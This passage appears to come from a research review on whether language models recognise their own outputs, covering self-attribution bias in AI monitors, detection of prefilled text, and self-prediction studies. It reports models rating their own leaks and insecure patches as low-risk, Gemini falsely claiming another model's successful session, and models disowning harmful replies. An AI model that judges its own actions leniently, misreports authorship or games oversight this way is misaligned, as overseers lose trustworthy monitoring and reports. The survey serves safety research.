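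The effect was larger for unsafe code. Khullar and colleagues planted fake maintainer comments in the software, instructing the model to use insecure practices such as unsafe database queries. They kept only the patches that followed these instructions and asked the model whether to approve them. In one setting, the self-attributing format made approval five times as likely. In the same-turn format, the misleading comment is still in the model's context when it gives its verdict, which may contribute to the leniency.

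In a simulation where an email assistant could leak confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but rated the same leak 0 when it appeared as its own action. Reversals toward greater caution were five to ten times less common. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 a larger budget for written reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

### Who generated the action matters

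The bias was much weaker when the model judged another model's patches in the same format. Both self-attributing formats then had an AUROC of 0.99, as good as a fresh context. The paper's text and the caption of its chart disagree on whether the judge was GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. But when Khullar and colleagues had every model rate every other model's patches, the largest increases also mostly occurred when a model judged its own work.

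This makes the bias easy to miss. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of examples, with the actions inserted into assistant turns, will usually measure the off-policy result and expect good performance. Once deployed, the monitor will judge its own actions and do worse.

The on-policy rule has exceptions. In 200 computer-use scenarios that the models had not generated, such as phishing emails, some ratings still shifted noticeably toward lower risk. When essays by others appeared in the models' own turn, three of ten models became more lenient on average and seven became more severe. Gemma 3 27B shifted most, becoming 2.42 points more severe.

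Khullar and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are short and simple. They did not test long sessions in which an agent takes many steps or has part of its history replaced by a summary, and they could do only limited testing of the effect on naturally occurring harmful actions. Their remedy is to copy the transcript and the action into a new context before asking for a judgment. This takes more computation than asking in the same conversation, where the model can reuse the agent's cached states.

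### Stated authorship

Telling a model that it had written an unsafe patch had little effect on its risk ratings in experiments by Khullar and colleagues. They presented identical patches in fresh contexts and varied only the wording, describing the patch as "your action", as another model's action, or without naming an author. A given model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. Leaving the patch in the context where the model had generated it lowered the ratings far more.

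Chae and colleagues seem to contradict this, because labels alone changed their judges' scores. They matched selections that a judge had rated about equally, then labeled each one as either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. All ten judges gave higher average scores to selections labeled as their own, by about 0.42 points on a 1-to-7 scale. That is 7 percent of the scale's range, compared with 5 percent for Khullar and colleagues' half point, so the two results are close in size. Labels can also influence judgments of story ingredients more easily than judgments of whether code is dangerous.

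Results on how labels affect self-preference are mixed. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on pairs of summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labeled as their own on one news dataset, but not clearly on the other. Llama 2 did not clearly switch on either. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, revealing the models' identities reduced self-preference by about 8 percent, although the researchers had expected an increase. These results suggest that hiding names, a common safeguard against biased judges, accomplishes little.

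### Does favoring imply recognizing?

Panickssery and colleagues point out that a model can prefer its own text without recognizing it. The preference is evidence of recognition only if it depends on who wrote the text, not on some property that another writer's text could share.

Chae and colleagues labeled selections by who had made them, and half of the labels were false. A judge that recognized its own choices should have been harder to mislead about them, but the labels had the same effect whether they were true or false. When selections were labeled "your own", judges gave an average of 4.92 to those they had made and 4.91 to those made by other models. The signature that a simple classifier could detect had no measurable effect on their ratings.

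Self-attribution bias is better evidence that a model's actual authorship matters, because neither the text nor the format alone produces the full effect. Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognize their own answers "in some way". Such recognition need not involve a judgment about authorship. If models were lenient because they believed "I wrote this", telling them so in the prompt should have made them much more lenient, unless they didn't believe the statement.

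Familiarity could explain the pattern instead. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that a model's next-token predictions are most certain when its own text appears in an assistant turn, which is also where Khullar and colleagues found the most leniency. Alternatively, the judgment may continue the computation that produced the action. When a model rates a patch it has just written, the rating may build on the internal states that led to the patch and repeat the same mistakes. A patch by another model would not come with those states, even in the same position.

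One way to separate these explanations would be to prefill an assistant turn with text that the model didn't write but that is as predictable to it as its own writing. G. found that Llama claims its base version's summaries about as readily as its own, so such text exists. If the model were also lenient toward this text, familiarity would be enough to explain the bias. Otherwise, the bias would depend on something specific to the run that generated the action.

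## Whether models notice words inserted into their own turns

A model that notices a prefill can't be relying on the assistant label, which marks the inserted words as its own. It may detect that the words don't fit the conversation, as any reader could, or it may use its internal states from before the reply, which may contain information about what it was about to write. Two experiments distinguish these explanations by changing the states while keeping the text the same.

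### Changing the states and keeping the words

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey prefilled a reply by Claude Opus 4.1 with the word "bread", which did not fit the conversation. When asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that, the model answered that the word was an accident, which anyone could have inferred from the transcript.

Lindsey then repeated the exchange while adding a concept vector, which represents an idea, to the model's internal states. Lindsey made the vector for capital letters, for example, by subtracting the states for a control prompt from the states for a prompt written in capitals. Adding a vector for "bread" to the states from before the prefilled reply made Opus 4.1 accept the word as intentional.

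The text was the same both times, so someone reading only the text would have had no reason to change their answer. The model's answer must therefore depend on its internal states from before the reply. Lindsey concludes that the model uses these states to judge whether it was responsible for the word. A more modest reading is that the vector makes the model treat bread as a subject of the conversation and accept words that fit it.

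Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the effect most strongly of the Claude models tested, and some others showed it more weakly. The effect was most sensitive to changes at an earlier layer than were two other introspective abilities that Lindsey tested in these models, which suggests a separate mechanism. Lindsey warns that adding vectors puts a model in an unnatural setting and that failures of introspection remain the norm.

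Asvin G. and Lindsey used states from real prompts instead of constructed vectors. They told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct there was a 50 percent chance that researchers had written the beginning of its reply. The model had to answer a question, analyze its own answer and end with a verdict, "prefilled" or "not prefilled". The questions came in pairs with the same number of tokens, such as an open request to think of a food and a specific request to describe haggis, so the researchers could overwrite the cached states for one with those for the other.

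They did this in two directions:

- In one, Llama answered the open request freely and correctly reported no prefill. After the researchers swapped in the states from the haggis request, it reported a prefill that did not exist. This worked for all eight topics at some timing of the swap, and for five when the swap took effect from the first generated token.
- In the other, the reply to the open request began with a prefilled opening about haggis. Across the five topics where short prefills reliably triggered detection, Llama gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. With the states from the haggis request in place, the probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth.

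The swap also worked when the researchers made it only after the answer was complete, just as Llama began its analysis. The model therefore seems to compare the reply with the earlier states when it has to give a verdict, not while it writes. To check whether this comparison uses the signals for entropy and surprise, Asvin G. and Lindsey split the effect of the swap into a part along the directions for those signals and a remainder. The part along those directions left the verdict unchanged, and the remainder reproduced the full effect. The lower entropy that models show on their own text is thus separate from this comparison.

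Llama's stated reasons did not match this mechanism. In one run without any swap, it called its reply prefilled because the first sentence seemed "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". But in the swap experiments, its verdict reversed even though the reply stayed the same, so style can't have determined the verdict.

Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the states at the user's tokens as a stored intention, such as the choice of a food. However, the states they swapped in came from a request that names haggis, so Llama may have behaved as though the user had asked about haggis and checked whether the reply matched, which any reader of that request could do. The unpatched results are better evidence of a stored choice, because haggis is a reasonable answer to a request for a food and Llama still flagged it. But "Haggis is" is an abrupt way to begin such an answer, and Llama might have detected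 the prefill from that.

Both experiments concern a model looking back within one context. Neither tested a fresh instance that reads the exchange as a quotation.

### A benchmark of small preferences

Safety researchers often insert text into a model's turns to test it in situations it seldom reaches on its own. If the model notices, it may behave differently, which makes the test misleading. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how often current models can tell inserted text from their own.

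A model that backs away from an inserted threat may be refusing to make threats rather than noticing the insertion. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues used trivial choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games. GPT-5 wrote the questions, and 1,527 remained after the researchers removed duplicates. Each model answered seven paraphrases of every question, and the researchers kept only the questions it answered the same way every time. Eight models had enough stable preferences for the test.

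There were three kinds of insertion:

- **Reasoning.** The model receives an unfinished passage of reasoning and continues it. Closed models don't accept text in their hidden reasoning, so the researchers put a visible reasoning block at the start of the reply.
- **Opening of the answer.** The model receives about the first 25 words of its answer, which break off in mid-sentence, and continues from there.
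- **Earlier turn.** The conversation contains a complete earlier reply that the model never gave, and the user then asks for one final answer.

Each insertion argued for or against the model's usual choice. In the main test, the tested model wrote the insertions itself in a separate run, where it was told to argue for a given side, so the text was off-policy even though it came from the same weights.

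The researchers measured detection by asking the model afterward whether its earlier content was genuine, allowing only "me" or "not me" as answers. They measured resistance by whether the model's final choice differed from the one the insertion favored. A model can resist without detecting the insertion, for example when its answer opens by praising a weekend in the city but ends by recommending the countryside.

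Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 35 percent of the inserted openings that argued against its preference, and it never flagged an untouched reply. That gives this balanced accuracy:

BA = ½ × (0.35 + 1.00) = 0.675

The 67.5 percent accuracy comes from a model that misses about two thirds of the insertions but raises no false alarms. Suppose it judges 200 conversations, half of which contain an insertion. It flags 35, all correctly, and accepts the other 165 as its own, but 65 of those contain inserted text. It is therefore wrong about four times in ten when it accepts a conversation.

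The table shows how Opus 4.5 responded to the three kinds of insertion when they argued against its preference.

| Insertion | Flagged | Flagged but still followed | Not flagged but abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Across all models and conditions, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (0.08). In about 40 percent of the cases where Opus 4.5 abandoned an inserted position, it gave no sign of having noticed anything. A researcher who checks only whether the model returns to its usual answer would therefore count many cases as detection even though the model still attributes the inserted text to itself.

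### Style prompts detection, and preference prompts resistance

To find out what makes models flag or resist an insertion, Wang and colleagues had four other models reword the insertions while keeping the same arguments. Rewording multiplied the odds of flagging an insertion by 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. It had little consistent effect on resistance.

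Resistance depended mainly on the position the insertion argued for. All eight models were much more likely to resist an insertion that went against their preference than one that favored it, with odds ratios from 6.5 to 32.4. Resistance thus looks mostly like a return to a stable habit, which doesn't require the model to know who wrote the text.

Gemini 3 Flash was an exception on detection because it responded to position rather than wording. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 almost never flagged ordinary insertions, although some flagged extreme ones. Gemma flagged 1 percent of insertions rewritten in capitals with exclamation marks, but 96 percent of those rewritten in a cutesy internet dialect.

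If a model detects insertions by their style, it should miss better imitations. The researchers gave the model writing the insertions five of the tested model's natural answers to imitate. Opus 4.5's detection rates fell from 34, 35 and 9 percent to 6, 0 and 0 percent, and Sonnet 4.5's detection rate for inserted reasoning fell from 89 to 4 percent. The same model wrote the insertions in both conditions, so the tested models had been detecting the difference between that model's natural answers and its answers under instruction.

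Opus 4.5 gave different reasons for its verdicts depending on the kind of insertion. Another model sorted 2,322 of these explanations. For inserted reasoning, Opus cited an odd structure in 97 percent of them, mostly the visible reasoning block, which it rarely writes in answer to casual questions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this test was imperfect because the block only stands in for the model's real hidden reasoning. For inserted openings, Opus cited a voice that did not sound like its own in 77 percent of explanations.

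For earlier turns, half of the explanations cited a contradiction between the inserted reply and the later one. Resistance can therefore help detection, because a model that returns to its usual preference creates a contradiction that it can notice when asked. An outside reader of the transcript could spot the same contradiction. The explanations are also only the model's stated reasons, and Llama's remark about its poetic tone suggests they shouldn't be taken at face value.

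### Asking in other ways

The default question was deliberately hard because the model had to answer at once, without written reasoning. Letting Opus 4.5 reason first raised its balanced accuracy on inserted reasoning from 72 to 96 percent, though elsewhere the paper reports about 67 percent for what appears to be the same default condition. Balanced accuracy was 86 percent when the question explained prefills and listed signs to look for, still without letting the model reason first. On inserted earlier turns, the two changes raised balanced accuracy from near chance to 69 to 72 percent. Under the strongest wording, Opus 4.5 detected 95 percent of the reasoning insertions.

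The wording of the question can also make models seem less able to detect insertions. When Wang and colleagues asked only whether the model had written every word of its earlier turns, without mentioning prefills, accuracy dropped in every condition. A warning at the start of the conversation raised detection by 24 to 28 points and resistance by 17 to 45. However, it also made the model depart from its own previous answer more often when that answer had not been altered, in 12 percent of cases rather than 1 percent.

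The higher figures are closer to the model's best performance, but they measure a different situation, in which the model has just read a list of warning signs and can search the text for them. An outside reader with the same list could do this too. None of these tests had another model read the transcript for comparison, so they don't show how much of the result depends on privileged access.

### Insertions that describe misbehavior

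In a safety test, Wang and colleagues used 500 synthetic transcripts, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which an AI agent does something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research or copying a model's weights to an unauthorized location. They cut each transcript off partway, presented it to a model as its own history and let the model continue. They then asked the model whether it had written the earlier messages. Claude Opus 4.5 answered "not me" 88 percent of the time.

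The test has no control because the researchers had no transcripts in which Opus 4.5 had misbehaved in this way on its own. Balanced accuracy depends partly on how often the model accepts such transcripts as its own. If it had accepted them all, the 88 percent would correspond to a balanced accuracy of 94 percent, and if it had disowned them all, 44 percent. A model that denies all bad conduct would do well in the test even if it could not tell who had acted.

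Bad content alone may not explain the denials, though. In a version of the preference test about ethics and power-seeking, Opus 4.5 resisted inserted reasoning much more often (87 percent versus 49 percent), but its detection of the insertions fell to about chance. When it objected, it called the question loaded or its previous answer overthought, and almost never described the text as inserted. The agent transcripts were also much longer and written by a different model.

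Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, tested ten open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families that had given harmful replies because of inserted text. After the reply, they asked the question Lindsey had used: "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Where the insertion had changed whether the model refused, the models said they had intended 25.3 percent of the replies on average.

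This figure also needs a comparison, because a model could disown everything it writes. Nguyen and colleagues therefore subtract the claim rate after an insertion from the claim rate without one:

Δ = P(claim | no insertion) − P(claim | insertion)

Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, 74.1 points. It claimed 12.7 percent of the replies that followed an insertion, and thus about 87 percent of those without one. The smallest models, with 3 or 4 billion parameters, had little or no gap, or in some cases a negative one.

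The answers depended on how the researchers asked the question. When they asked "Did anyone tamper with your response?", three of the larger Qwen models said no nearly every time, whether or not words had been inserted, so the gap between the two cases was zero. One of them, Qwen3-14B, had called most of the same replies accidents. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, both questions produced a gap, but of different sizes. Training the models to answer the first question correctly did not improve their answers to the second.

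These models seem to judge the reply by its content. When they disowned a harmful reply, they mostly cited safety rules or their practice of refusing such requests. Suppressing the internal signal associated with refusal reduced the gap to nearly zero. Suppressing a random signal also reduced it in most cases, so the gap does not depend only on the refusal signal. A model that reasons "I would not say that" can correctly identify an insertion without any trace of who wrote the words. The same reasoning would lead it to disown a harmful reply it had produced, which is the case that matters most to someone investigating an incident.

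### Claiming good work and disowning one's own

Researchers can get genuine transcripts of ordinary work and measure false alarms. Wang and colleagues collected sessions from six models doing SWE-bench software tasks, other agent tasks and everyday chats. They showed each model its own sessions and those of other models, all under the assistant label, and asked about authorship in four ways. They did not show Claude models sessions from other Claude models. The table gives the balanced accuracy for three models on the software tasks and the chats.

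| Model and type of session | Plain question | No mention of insertion | Reasons first | Prefills explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, software | 80.0% | 53.7% | 52.2% | 76.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 54.3% | 52.7% | 78.0% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.2, software | 41.0% | 42.2% | 55.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, chat | 52.3% | 55.2% | 50.5% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, chat | 49.8% | 49.3% | 52.5% | 58.7% |
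| GPT-5.2, chat | 74.0% | 53.5% | 65.8% | 72.9% |

No model did well in both settings. Opus 4.5 could separate the software sessions under two of the four wordings but was near chance on chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the reverse pattern. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on whatever cues are available in a setting, such as the format of tool calls or the length of a session. If the models had a general sense of authorship, their performance should carry over better from one setting to the other.

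Success was one cue, as Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a software session as their own if it had solved the problem. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro saw a session in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fixed a bug and the tests passed. Gemini claimed the work and added, "I remember the whole thinking process," though it had taken no part in the session. This bias resembles the tendency of models in pairwise tests to pick the best answer as their own. It also distorts accounts of failure, because a model with this bias will tend to disown sessions that went wrong, including its own.

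Claude Opus 4.6 erred in the other direction. It answered "not me" to software sessions almost regardless of who had written them, including most of its own successful ones. A test using only inserted sessions would therefore have shown nearly perfect detection, but the model's balanced accuracy on the plain question was 54.3 percent, close to chance. With prefills explained, it reached 86.3 percent, so the model can distinguish its own sessions from others under some conditions, and its tendency to deny authorship depends at least partly on the question.

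The testing software accidentally supplied another cue. Inspect, the framework the researchers used, stores an identifier with each GPT-5.2 message. When it reloaded a saved session, it sometimes added the identifier to the message as a coded tag. The tested model received the tag, but the viewer people use to read transcripts did not show it. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered "not me" but cited the tag as a reason, so its answer depended on a flaw in the software. The paper reports that Opus 4.5's attribution rate on chat transcripts was 34 percent with the tags and 10 percent without them. On software sessions, the rate was 8.5 points lower with the tags. Wang and colleagues advise testers to inspect the raw requests that a model receives.

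### Edited reasoning

Reasoning text seems the best place to look for self-knowledge, since a model writes it for its own use. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four open models could tell if someone had edited their reasoning. The models (gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a large Qwen3 model) worked on science, general knowledge and competition mathematics questions.

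The researchers edited half of the reasoning passages, so chance accuracy was 50 percent. Each edit inserted an irrelevant step, deleted the second half, paraphrased the reasoning, or replaced it with another model's reasoning on the same problem. The system prompt warned the models that the reasoning might have been edited. Accuracy was usually only modestly above chance, and the difference was often not statistically significant. Even when the second half was missing, most results on the science and general knowledge questions were not significantly above chance.

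In the most direct test of self-recognition, Napa and colleagues gave each model reasoning that another model had written, again edited in half of the cases, and asked the same question. If the models knew their own way of reasoning, they should have found edits to it more easily. The results were similarly weak. On the general knowledge questions, accuracy was about the same for a model's own reasoning and another model's, and none of the differences were statistically significant. Two models, gpt-oss and Kimi, did slightly better on other models' reasoning.

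The researchers conclude that the models detect abnormal reasoning in general, whether or not it is their own. This comparison used only 200 questions, so it could have missed a small advantage for a model's own reasoning. The models were also better at locating the kind of edit that would stand out to any reader, which fits the conclusion. When told that someone had changed one step, they found an irrelevant inserted step 42.5 to 89.5 percent of the time, but found a paraphrased or deleted step in only a few percent of cases.

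These results look far worse than Opus 4.5's 95 percent detection rate, but the two studies overlap very little. Napa and colleagues could not test closed frontier models, whose interfaces don't let researchers write into hidden reasoning. The open models in the preference benchmark also rarely flagged ordinary insertions. The Opus 4.5 result came from a visible reasoning block that the model cited as out of place.

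### Noticing without being asked

In nearly all these tests, the model learned from the question that an insertion was possible. To test models without this hint, Wang and colleagues took 198 existing conversations and replaced one assistant message in many of them with text from another source. They gave 14 models the altered and unaltered conversations and asked them only to keep helping with the task. Fewer than 1 percent of any model's replies mentioned tampering.

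The same models often noticed the replaced message when asked. Claude Opus 4.6 rated a replaced message as more suspicious than an original one about 80 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. GPT-5.2 reached 66 percent, and GPT-4o scored below chance. The tested models had not written the original messages either, so the test measures whether a model can spot a message that doesn't match its surroundings, not whether it recognizes its own writing.

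In one case, the researchers replaced a reply in a conversation about a Holocaust denier with a passage about an unrelated software tool. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of an insertion at 100 percent when asked directly, but when asked only to continue, it went on with the original subject and did not mention the passage.

Napa and colleagues found the same with edits to models' reasoning. Without a warning, the models detected the edits no more often than chance, so the researchers dropped that condition. A model's failure to mention an inserted passage is therefore very weak evidence that it accepts the passage as its own.

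## Whether a model knows things about itself that an outsider cannot learn

Unlike the tests with inserted text, studies of self-prediction compare the model with an outside reader. In these studies, a model answers questions about its own behavior.

### The self-against-other test

To find out whether model A has privileged access to facts about its own behavior, researchers train or prompt A with examples of how A behaves, and give model B the same examples. They then test both on new situations. If acc(X, Y) is the accuracy with which X predicts Y, A's advantage is

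acc(A, A) − acc(B, A)

If model A predicts itself better than model B predicts A, the result isn't conclusive, because A may be better at this kind of question. Researchers can check this by reversing the roles. If B also predicts itself better than A predicts B, a difference in general skill can't explain both results.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) defines introspection by comparing a model with an outsider. A model knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the same question and the first model's training data, does not. "I am GPT-4o" would probably fail this test, because the name is likely to appear in the training data or the prompt. "I am bad at three-digit multiplication" passes only if the stronger model could not infer it from records of failed multiplications in the training data.

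In an example from *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature. The person wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly says they have a fever, but anyone else could have read it too. Under the paper's definition, a model introspects only if its method of learning about itself is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

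### Dispositions and episodes

A model's claim about itself can describe a disposition, such as "I tend to name miso when someone asks for a food", or a single episode, such as "I named miso this time because the user had mentioned soup". A fresh instance could know about the disposition without knowing about the episode. If it saw the original prompt, it might also work out that the mention of soup made miso more likely, but it could not recover anything that the prompt and the weights do not determine.

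Dispositions also vary in scope, from narrow ones, such as the word a model is most likely to produce after a particular prompt, to broad ones, such as how often it gives way when users push back. The evidence for self-knowledge is much better for narrow dispositions.

### Predicting one's own short replies

Binder and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on narrow questions about how they would behave. In one example, a model continues the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with "Togo". In a separate conversation, the researchers ask it what the second character of its reply to that prompt would be, and the correct answer is "o". They ask for a property of the reply because a model could otherwise succeed by ignoring the question and continuing the list. The model has to answer without writing out its reasoning.

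Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own behavior about as well as a rule that always guesses the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and tested it on six kinds of prompt left out of training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent. For comparison, they also trained models on another model's behavior, using the same number and mix of examples.

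| Model whose replies are predicted | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behavior better than the other model did, although GPT-4o was more capable. In a separate check, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2 percent after about 10,000 examples, so the gap was not due to a shortage of examples. GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 points.

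The models also got better at predicting how often their replies would have a given property, although their training examples recorded only the most likely reply. For example, if a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent, the second character of its reply is "a" 70 percent of the time. On a task with lists of animals, self-prediction training reduced the average error in Llama's predicted probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while an outsider trained on the same behavior had an error of 21.3. Llama improved less on other properties.

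Binder and colleagues also changed a model's behavior after training it to predict itself. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies to ordinary prompts, without any new examples of self-prediction. This also changed how it replied to other prompts. On prompts where its reply had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and the old behavior 21.7 percent. A model that had only memorized facts about itself would have kept predicting the old behavior.

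Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Asked for the second character of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount", a model may internally compute "Fuji" and then extract the "u". The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked for the sentiment of a movie review they would write, the name of the main character in a story they would write, or the length of their own response. Self-simulation would explain these failures on long replies, because a model can't write a whole review while computing one token.

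Self-prediction also gave no advantage on a question closer to what users want to know. The researchers trained Llama to predict whether it would change its answer after a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" It was right 74.5 percent of the time, well above the 50 percent baseline, but GPT-4o trained to predict Llama's behavior was right 76.5 percent of the time. The training also didn't consistently improve results on other tests of self-knowledge.

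All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and they needed training before they showed any advantage. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, looked for an advantage without such training. They asked ten models, among them GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, to do four things:

- predict one of the first ten words of their reply
- predict which side of an ethical dilemma they would choose after reasoning about it
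- identify which of five paraphrased questions had produced a given reply
- guess a secret word from clues written by the same model

On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

Naphade and colleagues' evidence is weaker than Binder's. They did not train the outsiders on the model they had to predict, and they compared each model with an average over others, which a single well-informed outsider might beat. The test had only 796 items, and nearly every model scored above 90 percent on the clue game. Separately, GPT-5.2 was asked to predict, without reasoning, what it would eventually choose in a dilemma. Its prediction was closer to the choice it made after reasoning than its immediate answer was. No outsider was tested on this task, so another model might have predicted the choice equally well.

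### The temperature behind a sentence

A question about sampling temperature concerns a particular run, because the setting can change between runs. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a sentence and then say whether their temperature was high or low. The researchers varied the real temperature from 0 to 2 and asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" sentence or a sentence with no such description, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game).

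The models nearly always answered "high" after writing a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one. They were judging how strange the sentence was, even though it was strange because they had been told to be crazy.

The researchers then had every model judge sentences written at clearly low or high temperatures, including sentences by the other three. No model did better than guessing, and models judging their own sentences as they wrote them did no better than outsiders. Because every score was at chance, the test can't rule out that a model would have an advantage on an easier question. The comparison also put self-reports at a disadvantage, because the model wrote its self-report at the temperature under test, while the outside judges answered at temperature zero.

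Temperature is also an awkward thing to ask a model about, because it only rescales the finished scores and no internal state contains it. A model could in principle infer a high temperature from the low probabilities it gave its own words, which an outsider reading the sentence can't see. If these models had that information, they did not use it when asked about temperature.

### Broad tendencies

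Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested broad dispositions on nine public evaluations of behavior such as discrimination, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. They used nine models from six companies, three of them both with and without written reasoning. For each evaluation, they measured how often a model showed a given behavior under different conditions. In the test of sycophancy, for example, a condition is an exam subject, and the rate is how often the model drops a correct answer when the user objects. A predictor estimates the rates, and its score is the correlation between estimated and measured rates. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means the estimates don't indicate which conditions have higher rates.

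| Who makes the prediction | What the predictor receives | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | A description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | A description of the situation | +0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its own measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | The same measured rates | +0.28 |
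| The model, about itself | The exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | The exact test questions | +0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself, averaged | The exact test questions | +0.35 |
| No one; average of other models' measured rates | Their behavior on the same conditions | +0.53 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behavior no better than asking it about AI agents in general. The answers that other models gave about themselves predicted a model's behavior better than its own answers did (+0.35 against +0.24), but part of that gap may come from averaging, which cancels the errors of individual models. A comparison that avoids this problem uses one model's answers throughout. These had a correlation of +0.27 with the model's own behavior and +0.25 with the behavior of other models.

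A null result would mean little if the models all behaved alike, because there would be nothing specific to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in each model's rates is specific to that model:

share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measurements. The share ranges from about 0.04 on an evaluation of ability, where the models find the same subjects hard, to about 0.97 on evaluations of whether agents follow a company's policy. The share is also large on the discrimination evaluation, where a model's answers about itself scored +0.26, answers about AI agents in general +0.26 and other models' answers +0.29. The models had distinctive habits on this evaluation, but their answers about themselves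 didn't reflect those habits.

After Blandfort and Pawar removed what the other models' behavior already predicted, a model's predictions about itself, made while seeing the exact questions, still had a correlation of +0.12 with its behavior. They caution that this remaining correlation may come from reading the questions well, which an outsider could do too.

On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description consistently estimated rates lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, with a difference of 0.15. The frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were not reliably more accurate about themselves than the smaller models, though the study could have missed a small improvement.

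Blandfort and Pawar attribute the difference between their results and Binder's to the kind of fact the model is asked about. A model computes its reply to a particular prompt when it reads that prompt, so training can connect the result to a question about it. The share of arguments in which the model would back down depends on how its weights respond across many prompts, so no single computation contains it. When the researchers fine-tuned four models on their own behavior, training on single prompts improved predictions about single prompts but not about rates. Training on rates improved reports of rates, but only for the kinds of questions used in training. The training also changed the behavior the models were learning to predict, so their reports partly described how they had behaved before it.

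### Training models to explain what influenced them

The comparisons so far ask a model what it would do. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) asks what influences it. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: B" to exam questions and recorded whether removing the hint changed Qwen3-8B's answer, and what the new answer was. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict these results. Qwen, predicting its own behavior, was fully correct 83.4 percent of the time, compared with 58.1 percent for Llama. Without the training, Qwen rarely reported a hint's influence. It predicted a change in only 8.6 percent of cases and was fully correct 8.9 percent of the time.

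In another task, the researchers replaced part of Qwen's internal state with the state from a different sentence, for instance putting a state from "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the next word would change and what it would be. Qwen's predictions were fully correct 64.0 percent of the time and Llama's 54.1 percent.

The study trained only the explainer. Strictly speaking, the trained Qwen was explaining its earlier, untrained version, the same problem Blandfort and Pawar describe. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, looked at whether explanations can keep up as the model changes. They used hints in exam questions, moral judgments of stories from Reddit told in the first or third person, and requests the model might refuse depending on the user's stated role. In each case the model had to say how its answer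 would change without the hint or framing. The training labels came from the original model and stayed fixed. The objective was

L = E[−log p(e | q)] + λ · E[KL(p₀ ‖ p)]

The first term trains the model to reproduce the labeled explanation e for a question q. The second penalizes the model for drifting from its original behavior, measured by how much its current probabilities p differ from the original ones p₀. The coefficient λ sets the size of the penalty.

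The behavior of Qwen3-8B still drifted somewhat, and its explanations changed with it. When the old and current behavior required different explanations and the model's explanation matched one of them, it matched the current behavior 79, 82 and 63 percent of the time on the three tasks, even though the model was never trained on labels based on that behavior. Without the penalty (λ = 0), the behavior drifted further and the explanations matched the old labels better. The explanations followed the current behavior once λ reached about 0.005. Fixed labels from another family of models that behaved similarly could also produce this effect.

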